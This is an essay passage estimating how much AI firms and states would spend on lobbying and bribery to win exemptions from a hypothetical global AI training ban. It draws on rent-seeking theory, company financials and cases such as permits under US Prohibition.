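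Recorded lobbying may be small because firms are slow to start. William Kerr, William Lincoln and Prachi Mishra found in *The Dynamics of Firm Lobbying* (2014) that few American firms lobbied, and that those that did were mostly large and tended to keep lobbying year after year. They attribute this partly to the initial cost of getting involved in politics. When limits on visas for skilled workers tightened, the firms that began lobbying on immigration were mainly those already lobbying on other issues.

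### What the registers miss

American lobbying reports leave out a lot of political spending, such as most advertising and donations to friendly research groups. Election records have gaps too. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to an analysis by The Intercept summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

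Nobody knows how much lobbying goes unrecorded. Hillman and Ursprung point out that governments which benefit from handing out rents have no reason to collect the data. Economists have tried indirect measures instead, such as the number of lawyers in a population or of expensive restaurants and golf courses in the capital, but none of these gives a total.

Even if OpenAI and Anthropic spent ten times as much on lobbying as they report, the total would be only 0.5% of the $29 billion. Missing records therefore can't explain the paradox alone, but together with free-riding and weak influence they could explain a good part of it.

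### Does lobbying grow with the stakes?

The evidence on this is thin. Ansolabehere and colleagues studied campaign spending in elections for state governor from 1976 to 2000. Spending rose by about 1.2% when income per person rose by 1%, but it didn't change measurably when state government spending rose by 1%, even though there was more public money to compete for. These figures cover all campaign spending, most of which came from individuals, so companies might have behaved differently.

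Infobae reports that Nvidia's lobbying spending rose from $640,000 in 2024 to $6 million in 2025, as export controls threatened its sales in China. The company's market value rose about fivefold between the end of 2023 and late 2026, so its lobbying grew faster than its size. Size alone is a poor guide to lobbying spending, though. Nvidia is worth about four times the valuation Anthropic hopes for, but the two companies reported spending nearly the same amount on lobbying in the third quarter.

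Nvidia's ninefold increase began from a very low base, but it suggests that today's lobbying budgets are a poor guide to what companies would spend once a government threatened a large part of their business.

### When a company's survival depends on an exemption

A global ban could force a company that trains large general models to close unless it won an exemption. Several reasons for spending little on lobbying would then weaken.

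Companies competing for a licence could no longer free-ride on each other's lobbying, because each would need its own licence. Free-riding could still keep spending low on lobbying for a narrow definition of what the ban covers, since that would save the whole industry. But a developer that expected to fail without such a definition might pay for the entire campaign.

Risk aversion would also matter less, because a company that will close if it loses has less reason to save money, although its shareholders might prefer to close it early and keep the cash. How much the company could raise would limit its spending more, and investors may not lend much to a company that could soon be illegal.

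Lobbying might have more influence on the body that ran a ban than it has on Congress. Members of Congress answer to their voters and parties, which is the main reason donations affect their votes so little. The Director-General in the MIRI draft would have no voters and could authorise anything they considered safe. Hillman and Ursprung cite work by Roger Congleton suggesting that contestants spend more when one person hands out the rents than when a committee does. But either the United States or China could veto an authorisation, and a government that vetoed nearly everything would leave little to lobby for.

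Companies would also have fewer decision-makers to lobby. A company refused by one member of Congress can try hundreds of others, but it would have no alternative if the US or Chinese government refused an exemption. Competition among politicians would therefore probably no longer keep prices low.

Accountability to voters is the explanation most likely to still apply under a ban, at least in democracies. In a CNBC survey reported by UA.News, 52% of registered American voters said companies should pause the development of advanced AI until Congress passes rules for it. If the public stayed that worried under a ban, a politician could lose votes by openly exempting a famous AI company. The company would have more reason to ask for a change to a definition, which few voters would notice. China's leaders don't face competitive elections, so this restraint would be weaker there.

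Registers would probably miss even more than they do now. American law would still require companies to report lobbying in Washington, but it wouldn't cover what Chinese companies spent in Beijing. An international agency would need its own register.

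## How much would be spent on exemptions from an AI ban?

If a company's survival depended on an exemption, it would have reason to spend up to the exemption's full value, which is the difference between its profits with the exemption and its profits without it. Part of that figure can be worked out from company accounts, but the rest has to be guessed.

### The value to a firm

Most revenue goes on costs, so the rent is much smaller than revenue. Anthropic took in $16.96 billion from July to September 2026 but had operating expenses of $17.5 billion, leaving an operating loss of $567 million. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports these results from the company's stock-market filing. Without stock-based pay and charges for matching employees' donations, Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $2.5 billion, a margin of 15%.

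The company's net loss is even less informative. It was $104 billion over nine months, but Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) reports that $94.3 billion of this reflected changes in the value of financing agreements. These were mainly notes that investors could convert into shares, which became more valuable because Anthropic's own value rose.

OpenAI's figures are less certain because the company hasn't published accounts. In *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, Dina (2026) summarises reports from unnamed people that it took in $10 billion in the same quarter. In *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*, Jin reports an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, based on documents viewed by the Wall Street Journal. If the figures are taken at face value, the two companies lost about $8.4 billion between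 them in three months, though they count sales through cloud partners differently. So the freedom to train new models, which every developer has, earns these two companies no profit overall.

Market value is also a poor measure of the rent. Anthropic's share offering in November valued it at around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The shares opened 34% above the offer price and closed 17% above it. On that valuation, the company lost about $260 billion in market value during the day, though its right to train models had not changed.

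The $1.5 trillion also includes assets that a ban wouldn't affect. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, expected the company to hold well over $200 billion in cash and short-term investments after the offering. Shareholders could therefore lose up to $1.3 trillion, though a ban like the one in the MIRI draft would still let Anthropic sell its existing models.

A ban could even make those models more profitable for a while. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic kept 66 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying for serving customers, partner fees and marketing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. At least two-thirds of its computing spending went to training, research and internal use, and a ban would stop much of that. If customers stayed, the company could earn up to $45 billion a year at its third-quarter revenue.

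A firm without an exemption would have to rely on ageing products, and its customers would be more likely to leave for an exempt rival that kept improving its models. Anthropic seems to expect this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as claiming that the business will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to develop better AI.

The exempt firm's potential earnings are harder to guess. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* gives a revenue target of $190–200 billion for 2028. Suppose a firm with the only exemption reached $200 billion a year and kept 40%, or $80 billion, after paying for research. If it could have earned $30 billion a year from its old models without the exemption, the exemption would be worth $50 billion a year.

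Under less favourable assumptions, the exemption would be worthless. If the firm kept only 15% of the $200 billion because it continued to spend heavily on research, it would earn $30 billion, no more than it could have earned from the old models. At the other extreme, if it kept 66% and the old models would have earned nothing, the exemption would be worth about $130 billion a year.

Existing contracts could raise the value further. Tully counts $630 billion of Anthropic's deals for computing capacity, and the company can't cancel 70% of them. Suppose a firm without an exemption still owed $50 billion a year for chips it could no longer use or resell. Instead of earning $30 billion from its old models, it would lose $20 billion, so the exemption would be worth $100 billion a year instead of $50 billion. (Shareholders could limit their losses by letting the firm go bankrupt, in which case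 its suppliers would bear the rest.)

An exemption would also be worth less as officials granted more of them. Price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue growth by about $600 million, and OpenAI cut prices to win customers back. Two exempt firms would probably compete on price too, and each might earn much less than half of what a single exempt firm could.

### What a lasting exemption is worth today

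At $50 billion a year, an exemption that lasted for ever would be worth $500 billion to investors who want a return of 10%. But governments might abandon the ban, and the rent would then disappear as rivals resumed training. If there is a 10% chance of this after each year, the exemption is worth

$50 billion / (0.10 + 0.10) = $250 billion

This is the same as discounting the yearly profit at 20%. If the yearly chance of collapse were 40%, the exemption would be worth only $100 billion. Applicants would therefore spend less on exemptions from a ban they expected to fail.

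In *Enduring Rents*, Aidt and Hillman (2008) argue that the social cost of rent seeking is the present value of the contested rent, even when its holder may have to compete for it again. They also find that governments discourage rent seeking when they can't commit to protecting a rent or to keeping the policy that created it. The governments most determined to keep an AI ban would therefore also make its exemptions most valuable.

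### The value to a state

No share price shows what an exemption would be worth to a government, and the possible substitutes give very different answers. Consider a country about the size of the United States, with a $30 trillion economy and a $1 trillion defence budget. The assumptions in the middle column are guesses:

| Measure | Assumption | Value a year |
|---|---|---|
| Public spending on AI | The exemption is worth the $10 billion a year that the government spends on AI | $10 billion |
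| Defence budget | The exemption provides as much security as a tenth of the budget | $100 billion |
| Economic growth | Growth is half a percentage point faster | $150 billion in the first year, about $1.5 trillion in the tenth |

The highest estimate is 150 times the lowest, partly because the estimates measure different things. Public spending on AI is what a government pays for research and services, many of which it could continue under a ban. The defence figure is what the government would have to spend to get the same security another way. Faster growth would mostly benefit companies and households, so a government might not lobby as if it would receive the whole gain.

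The military value of an exemption depends on what other countries are allowed to do. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China stopped and the United States didn't, the American lead could grow every year. China would probably see that as a large loss even if it didn't want to train more powerful models itself.

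A government that believed the reasons for the ban might not want an exemption at all. Many experts put the chance that future AI causes human extinction at around 10%, according to Scher and colleagues. For a government that valued each of its 340 million citizens' lives at $10 million, an exemption worth $500 billion would be a bad bargain if it raised the chance of everyone dying by more than about one in 7,000. Such a government would have even more reason to oppose an exemption for a rival, because it would share the danger but not the benefits.

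For the estimate, assume that each of two rival states would gain $100 billion a year from an exemption and lose $100 billion a year if the other got it. At the same 20% discount rate, the gain and the loss are each worth $500 billion today.

### Two estimates of what firms would spend

In Tullock's raffle, five equal firms together spend 80% of the prize. For a lasting licence worth $250 billion, that comes to $200 billion, or $40 billion each. If they competed for a new one-year licence every year, they would spend $40 billion a year in total, which is also worth $200 billion when discounted at 20%.

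Assuming the firms are equal raises the total. If three of the five valued the licence at half as much as the other two do, those three would not lobby, and the remaining two would spend $125 billion.

The second estimate uses what companies spend now. OpenAI and Anthropic reported spending $3.64 million on US federal lobbying in the third quarter, compared with revenue of about $27 billion. The ratio is about 0.01%. Applied to a rent of $50 billion a year, it gives $5 million a year. (The unrounded ratio gives about $7 million.)

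The first estimate is 8,000 times the second, and neither is believable. At $500,000 a year for each lawyer, lobbyist or engineer, $200 billion would pay for 400,000 person-years of work on a single licence. Officials couldn't read what so many people wrote. Most of the money would have to be spent on other things, such as promises to build data centres or payments to governments.

Some of the firms couldn't raise $40 billion either. OpenAI has reportedly raised $11 billion as the first part of a round that may reach $20 billion, according to Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд*. Its $40 billion share of the contest would be twice the full round. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, before its share offering, but about $70 billion of its spending commitments fall due within a year.

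The $5 million estimate is too low for a different reason. It compares lobbying with the companies' whole revenue, but the laws they now lobby on would probably change that revenue by only a few per cent, whereas an exemption could decide whether a company had any new products to sell. The estimate also applies a share of revenue to a rent, which is a kind of profit, because the two companies have no combined profit to use instead.

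The ratio of lobbying spending to revenue is too unstable to extrapolate from. Combined lobbying spending by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia rose by 61% in a year, according to Infobae, while the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose more than fivefold. If those two companies' lobbying spending grew at the same rate as the three-company total, the ratio was more than three times as high a year earlier, and the same method would have given a much larger estimate.

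American lobbying may also be a poor guide to what firms would spend in Beijing. Hillman and Ursprung argue that people in autocracies can seek favours for themselves instead of as members of a group, so the models that predict high spending fit better there. The cost of a licence that needs both American and Chinese approval could therefore depend mainly on the country with fewer restraints.

### What tariffs and treaties add

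Comparing political spending with what is at stake removes much of the gap. Donations by AI companies and investors before the 2026 elections, plus a year of lobbying by OpenAI and Anthropic, came to about 0.7% of what the two companies' owners would lose if their value fell by 1%. The same share of a $250 billion licence would be $1.75 billion. This is less than a hundredth of the raffle's prediction, but 70 times $25 million, the present value of $5 million a year. The 1% is a guess, and if the laws at stake could change the companies' value by 5%, the estimate would fall to about $350 million.

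Free-riding probably keeps election spending low, so the tariff exclusions resemble a contest for a single licence a little more closely than elections do. Preparing the requests cost importers, at a guess, between 4% and 19% of the duties they saved. For a licence worth $250 billion, those shares would be $10 billion and $48 billion.

But these percentages are probably too high for such a large prize. The average approved request saved about $2 million, and a request for a product worth a thousand times as much would not have cost a thousand times as much to write. If each of five AI firms spent $100 million on tests and legal work for its application, the total would be 0.2% of the value of the licence. Any further spending would have to go on trying to outdo rivals, and nobody recorded how much importers spent trying to outdo theirs.

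The cellular lotteries have the same weakness. Applicants probably spent 20–33% of what the licences were worth, and the same share of the AI licence's value would be $50–83 billion. But that money went on a huge number of cheap applications, and only a few firms could use a licence for a very large training run.

Nvidia's exports to China suggest that the largest payments may go to governments rather than lobbyists. If half of Nvidia's sales there were profit, the 25% fee would take half of the rent, while the company's recorded lobbying spending on all subjects comes to less than 0.1% of the rent. A government could thus collect a large part of a rent while using up hardly any resources.

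Nobody has calculated what India's nuclear waiver or Japan's whaling votes were worth to them, so the treaty cases don't show what share of that value the two countries spent. They do show that votes can be cheap, since Japan's extra aid to the four small states that mattered most to the result came to less than $1.4 million a year per vote. At that price, 50 votes would cost $70 million a year, or 0.14% of a $50 billion rent. The price would rise if several rich states or companies were bidding for the same votes, but even at a hundred times the price, the votes would cost 14% of the rent.

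Based on these cases, it is reasonable to expect companies to spend between 1% and 20% of the licence's value, or $2.5–50 billion. This range is a judgement, because none of the cases involved a few companies competing for one prize of this size, but it narrows the gap between the high and low estimates from 8,000-fold to 20-fold.

Setting the decisiveness *r* at 0.1, instead of the raffle's 1, gives a single figure inside this range. Five equal firms then spend 8% of the prize, or $20 billion. With *r* this low, a firm that doubled its spending would raise its chance of winning from 20% to only about 21%. Here *r* stands for everything that holds spending down, including limited budgets and doubts about how officials decide, so it isn't a prediction of how honest or careful officials would be.

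### Three scenarios

The same method can also compare a licence with other kinds of exemption. In the definition scenario, narrower wording would be worth $5 billion a year to each of ten developers and would cost each of ten others, which already have exemptions, the same amount. Neither side shares its lobbying costs. The first ten developers' combined gain of $50 billion a year equals the value of the single licence.

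| | Licence for one firm | Narrow definition | Exemption for one of two states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contestants | 5 equal firms | 10 developers against 10 exempt firms | 2 equal states |
| Stake each year | $50 billion for the winner | $5 billion for each firm | $100 billion gain or $100 billion loss |
| Stake today, at 20% | $250 billion | $25 billion for each firm | $500 billion gain or $500 billion loss |
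| Total spending if r = 1 | $200 billion | $12.5 billion | $500 billion |
| Total spending if r = 0.1 | $20 billion | $1.25 billion | $50 billion |
| Share wasted (a guess) | 60% | 60% | 25% |
| Waste if r = 1 | $120 billion | $7.5 billion | $125 billion |
| Waste if r = 0.1 | $12 billion | $0.75 billion | $12.5 billion |

Because of free-riding, spending on the definition would be only a sixteenth of spending on the licence, even though the developers have the same total amount to gain. If both sides organised perfectly, spending on the definition would rise tenfold, to $12.5 billion with *r* at 0.1. That would still be less than spending on the licence, because two sides would be competing instead of five separate firms.

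The 60% figure comes from a hypothetical example in which five firms compete for a $3 billion permission, and no study supports it for AI. It could be much too high if applicants mostly offered governments a share of their sales, as Nvidia did, because nearly all the spending would then be a transfer. It could also be too low if applicants built unneeded data centres to qualify.

States would probably waste a smaller share of their spending than firms because they can pay each other in aid and trade, which are mainly transfers. The two states spend two and a half times as much as the five firms, but if they waste 25% of it, which is a guess, they waste about the same amount.

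The scenario for states assumes that neither state can veto the other's exemption, so it is more relevant to two regional rivals outside the Executive Council than to the United States and China. However, smaller countries would usually have less at stake.

Despite the smaller waste, a definition that let ten developers resume dangerous training could do far more harm than a single closely supervised licence.

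### If the rent were ten times larger

An exemption might become much more valuable if AI turned out to be more profitable than expected, or if the ban cut off more of the alternatives. In the simple models, raising every stake tenfold raises spending and waste tenfold and leaves the dissipation rate unchanged. But such a large change would probably affect other inputs too. The table shows one possible complication for each scenario, with *r* at 0.1:

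| Scenario | Original spending | Stakes ten times larger | With a further change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for one firm | $20 billion | $200 billion | $80 billion if the yearly chance that the ban collapses rises from 10% to 40% |
| Narrow definition | $1.25 billion | $12.5 billion | $125 billion if both sides also organise |
| Exemption for one of two states | $50 billion | $500 billion | $275 billion if only the gain rises and the loss stays the same |

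A more valuable licence could weaken the ban. Firms that failed to get one would have more reason to cheat or campaign for repeal, and states would have more reason to leave the agreement. If applicants expected this, they would spend less on seeking a licence, because its advantage might soon disappear. In the table, a higher chance of collapse reduces the increase in spending from tenfold to fourfold.

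Limits on what firms can raise would matter more if officials were easier to sway. With *r* at 1, each of the five firms would want to spend $400 billion on a licence worth $2.5 trillion. By comparison, Anthropic's share sales, including private placements, raised about $107 billion in total. If no firm could spend more than $100 billion, total spending would fall from $2 trillion to $500 billion, and the dissipation rate would fall from 80% to 20%. The total would still be higher than the $200 billion firms would spend if officials were harder to sway.

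Spending could also rise faster than the stakes. Ten developers that each stood to gain $25 billion might not bother to build an association that could make them all pay. At $250 billion each they probably would, and their opponents would have as much reason to organise. Spending would then rise a hundredfold while the stakes rose tenfold. Today's low spending on industry-wide rules is therefore a poor guide to spending under a severe ban.

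For states, the effect depends on why the stakes rise. A purely commercial discovery would increase the gain more than the rival's loss, and spending would rise by a factor of 5.5. A military discovery would increase both, and a state might then refuse to join the ban instead of competing for an exemption, which would end both the agreement and the lobbying.

### The inputs that matter most

For the single licence, changing one input at a time from the $20 billion estimate gives these results:

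| Input | Low value | High value | Waste, from low to high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisiveness, r | 0.01 | 1 | $1.2–120 billion |
| Value a year | $10 billion | $130 billion | $2.4–31 billion |
| Share of spending wasted | 10% | 90% | $2–18 billion |
| Discount rate | 50% | 10% | $4.8–24 billion |
| Number of equal firms | 2 | 20 | $7.5–14 billion |

Decisiveness matters most, but the available evidence on it is weak, and it depends on rules that nobody has written. The number of firms is the easiest input to predict, although it matters least.

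The yearly value of the licence comes next. Anthropic's filing helps us estimate the costs of serving customers, but it doesn't show how many of them would leave for an exempt rival. The table omits the number of licences because it affects the other inputs. A second licence would make the first less valuable and improve each applicant's chance of winning one.

When firms lobby over the definition, whether they share the cost can change the total tenfold, as much as a tenfold change in their stakes would. For states, the main problem is estimating the value of an exemption, because the possible measures differ by a factor of 150, more than the range assumed for *r*. None of those measures includes what a government would pay to keep a rival from getting ahead.

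The uncertainty is much greater when several inputs change together. The waste from the single licence would be about $10 million if every input in the table took its low value, and about $1.1 trillion if every input took its high value. Neither combination is likely, since officials who were very easy to sway would probably also make the ban less durable. The $12 billion figure is therefore best read as billions of dollars rather than millions, and it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

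## When would lobbying turn into bribery?

In the estimate for a single training licence, five firms together spend $20 billion. A tiny part of that sum would make an official who helps make the decision very rich. Lobbying becomes bribery when a payment benefits the official personally and buys a decision. Nvidia agreed to give the US government a share of its chip sales, but this wasn't a bribe, because no official could keep the money. A donation to an official's party, or a well-paid job once the official leaves office, is harder to classify.

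### Why bribes still cause waste

A bribe itself wastes little because it is a transfer, whereas most lobbying uses up people's work. But people also compete for posts that attract bribes, and that competition can be wasteful. *Hierarchical Structure and The Social Costs of Bribes and Transfers* (Hillman and Katz, 1987) studies what happens when bribes pass up a hierarchy of officials. Suppose firms spend $100 million on an exemption, of which $80 million is bribes and $20 million is waste. Candidates for the official's post will then spend up to $80 million to get it. If they spend the full amount and 80% of it goes on bribes to whoever makes the appointment, the other $16 million is waste. A similar contest for the power to make appointments would waste another $12.8 million. After three rounds the waste comes to about $49 million, and with enough levels it approaches the full $100 million.

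The MIRI draft has a short hierarchy, since the two governments on the Executive Council appoint the Director-General directly. With only two rounds, the waste in this example would be $36 million. It would be lower still if governments chose candidates for their nationality or expertise, which money can't easily buy. However, a post known to attract bribes will appeal most to people who intend to take them.

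Secrecy adds to the harm bribery does. Shleifer and Vishny (1993), in *Corruption*, argue that because bribery is illegal and has to stay hidden, it distorts decisions much more than taxation does. No court will enforce a corrupt bargain, so an official can take the money and then ask for more. Officials also have a reason to favour decisions in which a bribe is easiest to hide. Under an AI ban, they might prefer vague safety tests to a fixed computation limit, which outsiders could check.

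Shleifer and Vishny also consider what happens when a firm needs permits from several officials who set their bribes separately. Suppose 100 firms want approval for training runs, and the value they place on it is spread evenly from nothing to $100 million. A single corrupt official would collect the most by asking for $50 million, which about 50 firms would pay. If an American and a Chinese inspector each set a price without consulting the other, each would ask for about $33 million, so firms would face a total of about $67 million and only about 33 would pay. The two inspectors would together collect $2.2 billion, less than the $2.5 billion a single official could collect. About 17 fewer firms would get approval, which is a loss only if their projects were harmless and a gain if they were dangerous.

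Some economists have defended bribes as a way around bad rules. Nathaniel Leff argued in 1964 that corruption may lead to a better result when a government has made a mistake (cited in Bardhan 1997). A bribe could, for example, exempt a harmless weather model from the ban if the definition of AI covers it by accident. But the firm that offers the largest bribe has the most to gain, and it could have more to gain because it spends less on safety. Bribes also weaken the penalties for breaking the ban. If illegal training carries a $1 billion fine but an inspector will ignore it for $50 million, the effective penalty is $50 million.

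### What a corrupt official risks

An official who takes a bribe risks losing a good job. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers*, built a model of corruption on this risk. In its simplest form, an official who cares only about money refuses a bribe as long as

chance of detection × value of the lost post > bribe

The value of the post is what the official would lose by being dismissed, which is the difference between the pay and pension and what the official could earn elsewhere. Suppose this comes to $2 million, and the chance of detection is 20%. The expected loss is then $400,000, so any larger bribe is worth taking. (If a caught official must also hand over the bribe, the threshold rises to $500,000.)

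A government can raise the threshold by monitoring officials more closely or paying them more. High pay is expensive, but Becker and Stigler suggest recovering the cost by charging officials an entrance fee when they take the job. The difficulty is that the deterrent has to grow in proportion to the bribe, and a licence worth $250 billion could support enormous bribes:

| Bribe | Share of the licence's value | Value of post needed at 20% detection | Value of post needed at 50% detection |
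|---|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | 0.00016% | $2 million | $0.8 million |
| $10 million | 0.004% | $50 million | $20 million |
| $250 million | 0.1% | $1.25 billion | $500 million |
| $2.5 billion | 1% | $12.5 billion | $5 billion |

No government would pay an inspector $12.5 billion. Better detection isn't enough either, because even an official who was certain to lose a $2 million post would profit from a $10 million bribe. If the official also risked prison and would give up $50 million to avoid it, the smallest bribe worth taking at a 20% chance of detection would rise from $400,000 to $10.4 million, but the firm could still afford far more.

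Firms face a similar calculation. Suppose five equal firms each have a 20% chance of winning the $250 billion licence, and one can guarantee a win by paying a bribe. If there is a 20% chance that investigators discover the bribe and revoke the licence, the firm still gains $150 billion on average, before subtracting the bribe. Removing that gain would take a fine of about $750 billion, half the value that investors put on Anthropic at its share offering. Executives might be easier to deter, because they would go to prison while shareholders kept most of the profit. But an executive who owned 1% of the firm would gain $1.5 billion from the bribe on average.

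Bribery is less likely than these calculations suggest, because the model leaves out the many officials who refuse bribes because they think taking them is wrong. A firm would also have to approach several people. If it needed ten officials and each had a 20% chance of reporting it, there would be only an 11% chance that none of them did. The condition is most useful for showing that a salary high enough to keep a tax inspector honest could be far too low for someone who controls a training licence.

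Bribes can also be much smaller than the licence is worth. *Trivial Bribes and the Corruption Ban* (Rasmusen and Ramseyer, 1994) explains why legislators might sell their votes for less than they would lose if the measure passed. Suppose nine delegates vote on a narrower definition of AI, and each would lose $1 million worth of public support if it passed. A delegate who expects at least five others to vote for it will lose the $1 million anyway, so he gains by accepting even $1,000 for his vote. If all nine reason this way, the definition passes for $9,000 in bribes. Rasmusen and Ramseyer argue that legislators may accept a ban on bribery to protect themselves from this. Such an outcome is less likely where the United States and China each have a veto, since neither can assume that the decision will go through without its consent.

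### Do larger rents bring more corruption?

Larger rents make larger bribes possible, but they also give the public more reason to watch officials. Ades and Di Tella (1999), in *Rents, Competition, and Corruption*, therefore consider the effect of competition on corruption ambiguous in theory, and they tested it by comparing countries. One of their measures of competition was imports as a share of national output, because domestic firms that face little foreign competition can charge more and earn larger rents.

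They found less corruption in countries with higher imports. Most of their estimates imply that raising the import share by 10 percentage points lowers a country's score on a ten-point corruption scale by about 0.2 points, though one estimate was 1.3 points.

*Panel Data Analysis of the Time-Varying Determinants of Corruption* (Fréchette, 2006) repeated the test with ratings of up to 135 countries from 1982 to 1997. Fréchette compared each country with itself in other years, which removes the effect of anything that stays the same, such as a culture of never reporting wrongdoing. Using only this method, he estimated the effect of a 10-point rise in imports at less than 0.1 points.

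Corruption can also affect imports, since corrupt officials may block foreign goods. Fréchette tried to remove this influence by using only the changes in imports predicted by changes in population and in the income of the country's main export customer. The estimated effect then rose to about 1.3 points. At that size, a typical difference in import share (one standard deviation, or 23 percentage points) would change a country's score by 2.9 points, roughly the gap between the United Kingdom and Brazil.

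His other measure of rents was the share of fuel and minerals in exports. Oil and metals often sell for far more than they cost to extract, so officials who control access to them have something valuable to sell. Corruption rose with it too, but a typical difference in the share changed the corruption score by only 0.27 points, about the gap between Belgium and Australia.

The large estimate for imports deserves some doubt. Fréchette justified using population on the grounds that larger countries import a smaller share of what they use. Yet in his data, a country's import share rose when its population grew. Populations usually grow steadily, so the method may be picking up something else that changed over those years. Fréchette found no general time trend in corruption, but he tested for one only in the versions that did not compare each country with itself.

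The corruption scores are also expert opinions, taken from a guide that advises businesses on political risk, and the experts may assume that oil exporters are corrupt. Comparing each country with itself over time helps only if the experts judge changes correctly. For 1996 and 1997, the three best-known indexes agreed closely about which countries were more corrupt (correlations of 0.78 to 0.97), but less closely about deviations from each country's average (0.42 to 0.58). *Corruption and market competition*, a critical review of this literature, adds that definitions of corruption reflect cultural assumptions.

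Rents may increase corruption more where institutions are weak. *Commodities and Corruption* (Neudorfer, 2018) found that among countries with large natural resources, poor autocracies are on average more corrupt than rich democracies. Overall, the evidence makes it likely that valuable exemptions would increase corruption, but it doesn't show by how much, because it compares whole economies, whereas an AI ban might give a handful of officials control over one extremely valuable licence.

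### When firms bribe and when they lobby

A firm that finds a rule too costly can obey it, bribe an official to ignore it, or lobby the government to change it. Bård Harstad and Jakob Svensson compared these choices in *Bribes, Lobbying, and Development* (2011). In their model, a bribe gets one firm around the rule for a while, but the official can't credibly promise not to ask for another. Lobbying costs more at the start but can change the rule for longer.

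Suppose an inspector wants $5 million a year to overlook a small developer's training runs, while a campaign to relax the rule would cost $40 million. At a discount rate of 20%, the yearly bribes would cost the equivalent of $25 million today, so bribery is cheaper. If the developer grows and the inspector raises the price to $20 million a year, the equivalent cost rises to $100 million, and the developer would do better to lobby.

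Harstad and Svensson use this reasoning to explain why firms tend to bribe in poor countries and lobby in rich ones. Firms don't always switch from bribing to lobbying, though. If they expect officials to demand more from them as they grow, they may invest too little to reach the size at which lobbying becomes worthwhile.

By this account, the largest AI developers would lobby over the terms of a ban and smaller ones would be more likely to bribe inspectors. But a global ban could make bribery attractive to large firms too. Either the United States or China could veto a change to a definition, so lobbying might fail however much a firm spent. A new definition would also let in competitors, while a secret favour from an inspector would leave the firm's rent intact.

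### Permits for alcohol under Prohibition

The United States banned the production and sale of alcoholic drinks from January 1920 to December 1933, but the law exempted several uses. Doctors with a permit could prescribe a patient up to a pint of spirits every ten days, and pharmacies with a permit could sell it. Manufacturers could get alcohol for products such as perfume and hair tonic. The Treasury's Prohibition Unit issued the permits and also enforced the ban.

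Within about six months, some 15,000 doctors and 57,000 pharmacists and drug manufacturers had applied for the permits. Many had honest reasons, but a permit was also excellent cover for bootlegging. Some companies that bought industrial alcohol for hair tonic sold it to people who removed the chemicals that made it undrinkable.

Whiskey distilled before Prohibition lay in guarded warehouses, and its owners needed permits to take it out for medical use. George Remus, a lawyer who became a bootlegger in Cincinnati, bought distilleries to get their whiskey and bought drug companies to get the permits. He then had thieves rob his own trucks so he could sell the whiskey illegally.

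In 1924, Remus told a Senate committee that he had paid more than $250,000 to Jess Smith, a close friend of Attorney General Harry Daugherty, for permits and protection from prosecution. Smith had died the year before, so no court tested the claim. If he did pay, the money didn't keep him out of federal prison, and he had no way to enforce a secret deal.

Prohibition Unit agents had little to lose by taking bribes. They typically earned less than $2,000 a year in the early 1920s, and until 1927 they got their jobs through political connections instead of civil service exams. Suppose an agent earned $300 a year more than he could in any other job and expected to stay for ten years. Losing the job would cost him $3,000. With a 20% chance of detection, his expected loss from taking a bribe would be $600, which a bootlegger could earn back from a single truckload of whiskey.

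By June 1930, the government had made 17,972 appointments to the Prohibition service and dismissed 1,604 people for cause, or about 9%, according to the *Report on the Enforcement of the Prohibition Laws* (1931) by George Wickersham's presidential commission. The causes included bribery, extortion, theft and forgery. Another 11,982 people had left without any finding against them, so most didn't keep these jobs for long, which made the threat of dismissal even weaker.

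The 9% is a poor measure of how many officials were corrupt. It includes people dismissed for other misconduct and excludes everyone who took bribes without being caught. It also covers the whole service, most of whose employees didn't issue permits. Convictions were rarer than dismissals, since prosecutors needed stronger evidence. One of the best-known convictions came in 1924, when a jury found Gaston Means, a former Justice Department investigator, guilty of conspiring to violate the Prohibition law.

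Corruption would be easier to detect under an AI ban than it was under Prohibition. Anyone could make alcohol at home, and millions of people wanted to buy it, whereas a large training run needs a data centre that inspectors can watch. There would also be far fewer permits, so investigators could examine each one closely. But each permit would be worth far more than a pharmacy's permit was under Prohibition, so the few officials who grant them would face much greater temptation. Medical exemptions would probably cause the problems most like those of Prohibition, because they could attract thousands of applicants whose claims are hard to check.

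### Threats and delays

In the examples so far, firms approach officials to get something they want, but officials can also make the first move. Fred McChesney's *Rent Extraction and Rent Creation in the Economic Theory of Regulation* (1987) describes how a politician threatens a firm with a costly law and the firm pays to stop it. The firm gains nothing it didn't already have, and if it pays, there may be no new law for anyone to notice.

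In one of McChesney's examples, Congress told a federal agency to write rules for used-car dealers, who then donated to members of Congress. In 1982 Congress vetoed the agency's rule, which would have made dealers disclose known defects. This sequence fits his theory, but some members may simply have thought the rule was bad. The same doubt would arise if a politician proposed to ban AI training and dropped the idea after receiving donations from developers.

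Once a ban was in force, officials could extract payments by delaying a decision. If a licence earned $50 billion a year and had a fixed end date, each day of delay would cost the firm about $137 million. About four minutes of delay would cost it $400,000, the amount that would tempt the official with the $2 million post.

*Does Grease Money Speed Wheels Commerce* reports surveys in which firms that paid more bribes spent more of their managers' time dealing with officials. This supports the economist Gunnar Myrdal's view that officials create delays in order to collect bribes, which Kulshreshtha (2003) contrasts with the belief that bribes help firms get past slow officials. Some firms might need more meetings and pay more bribes simply because their business is complicated, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that bribes save time.

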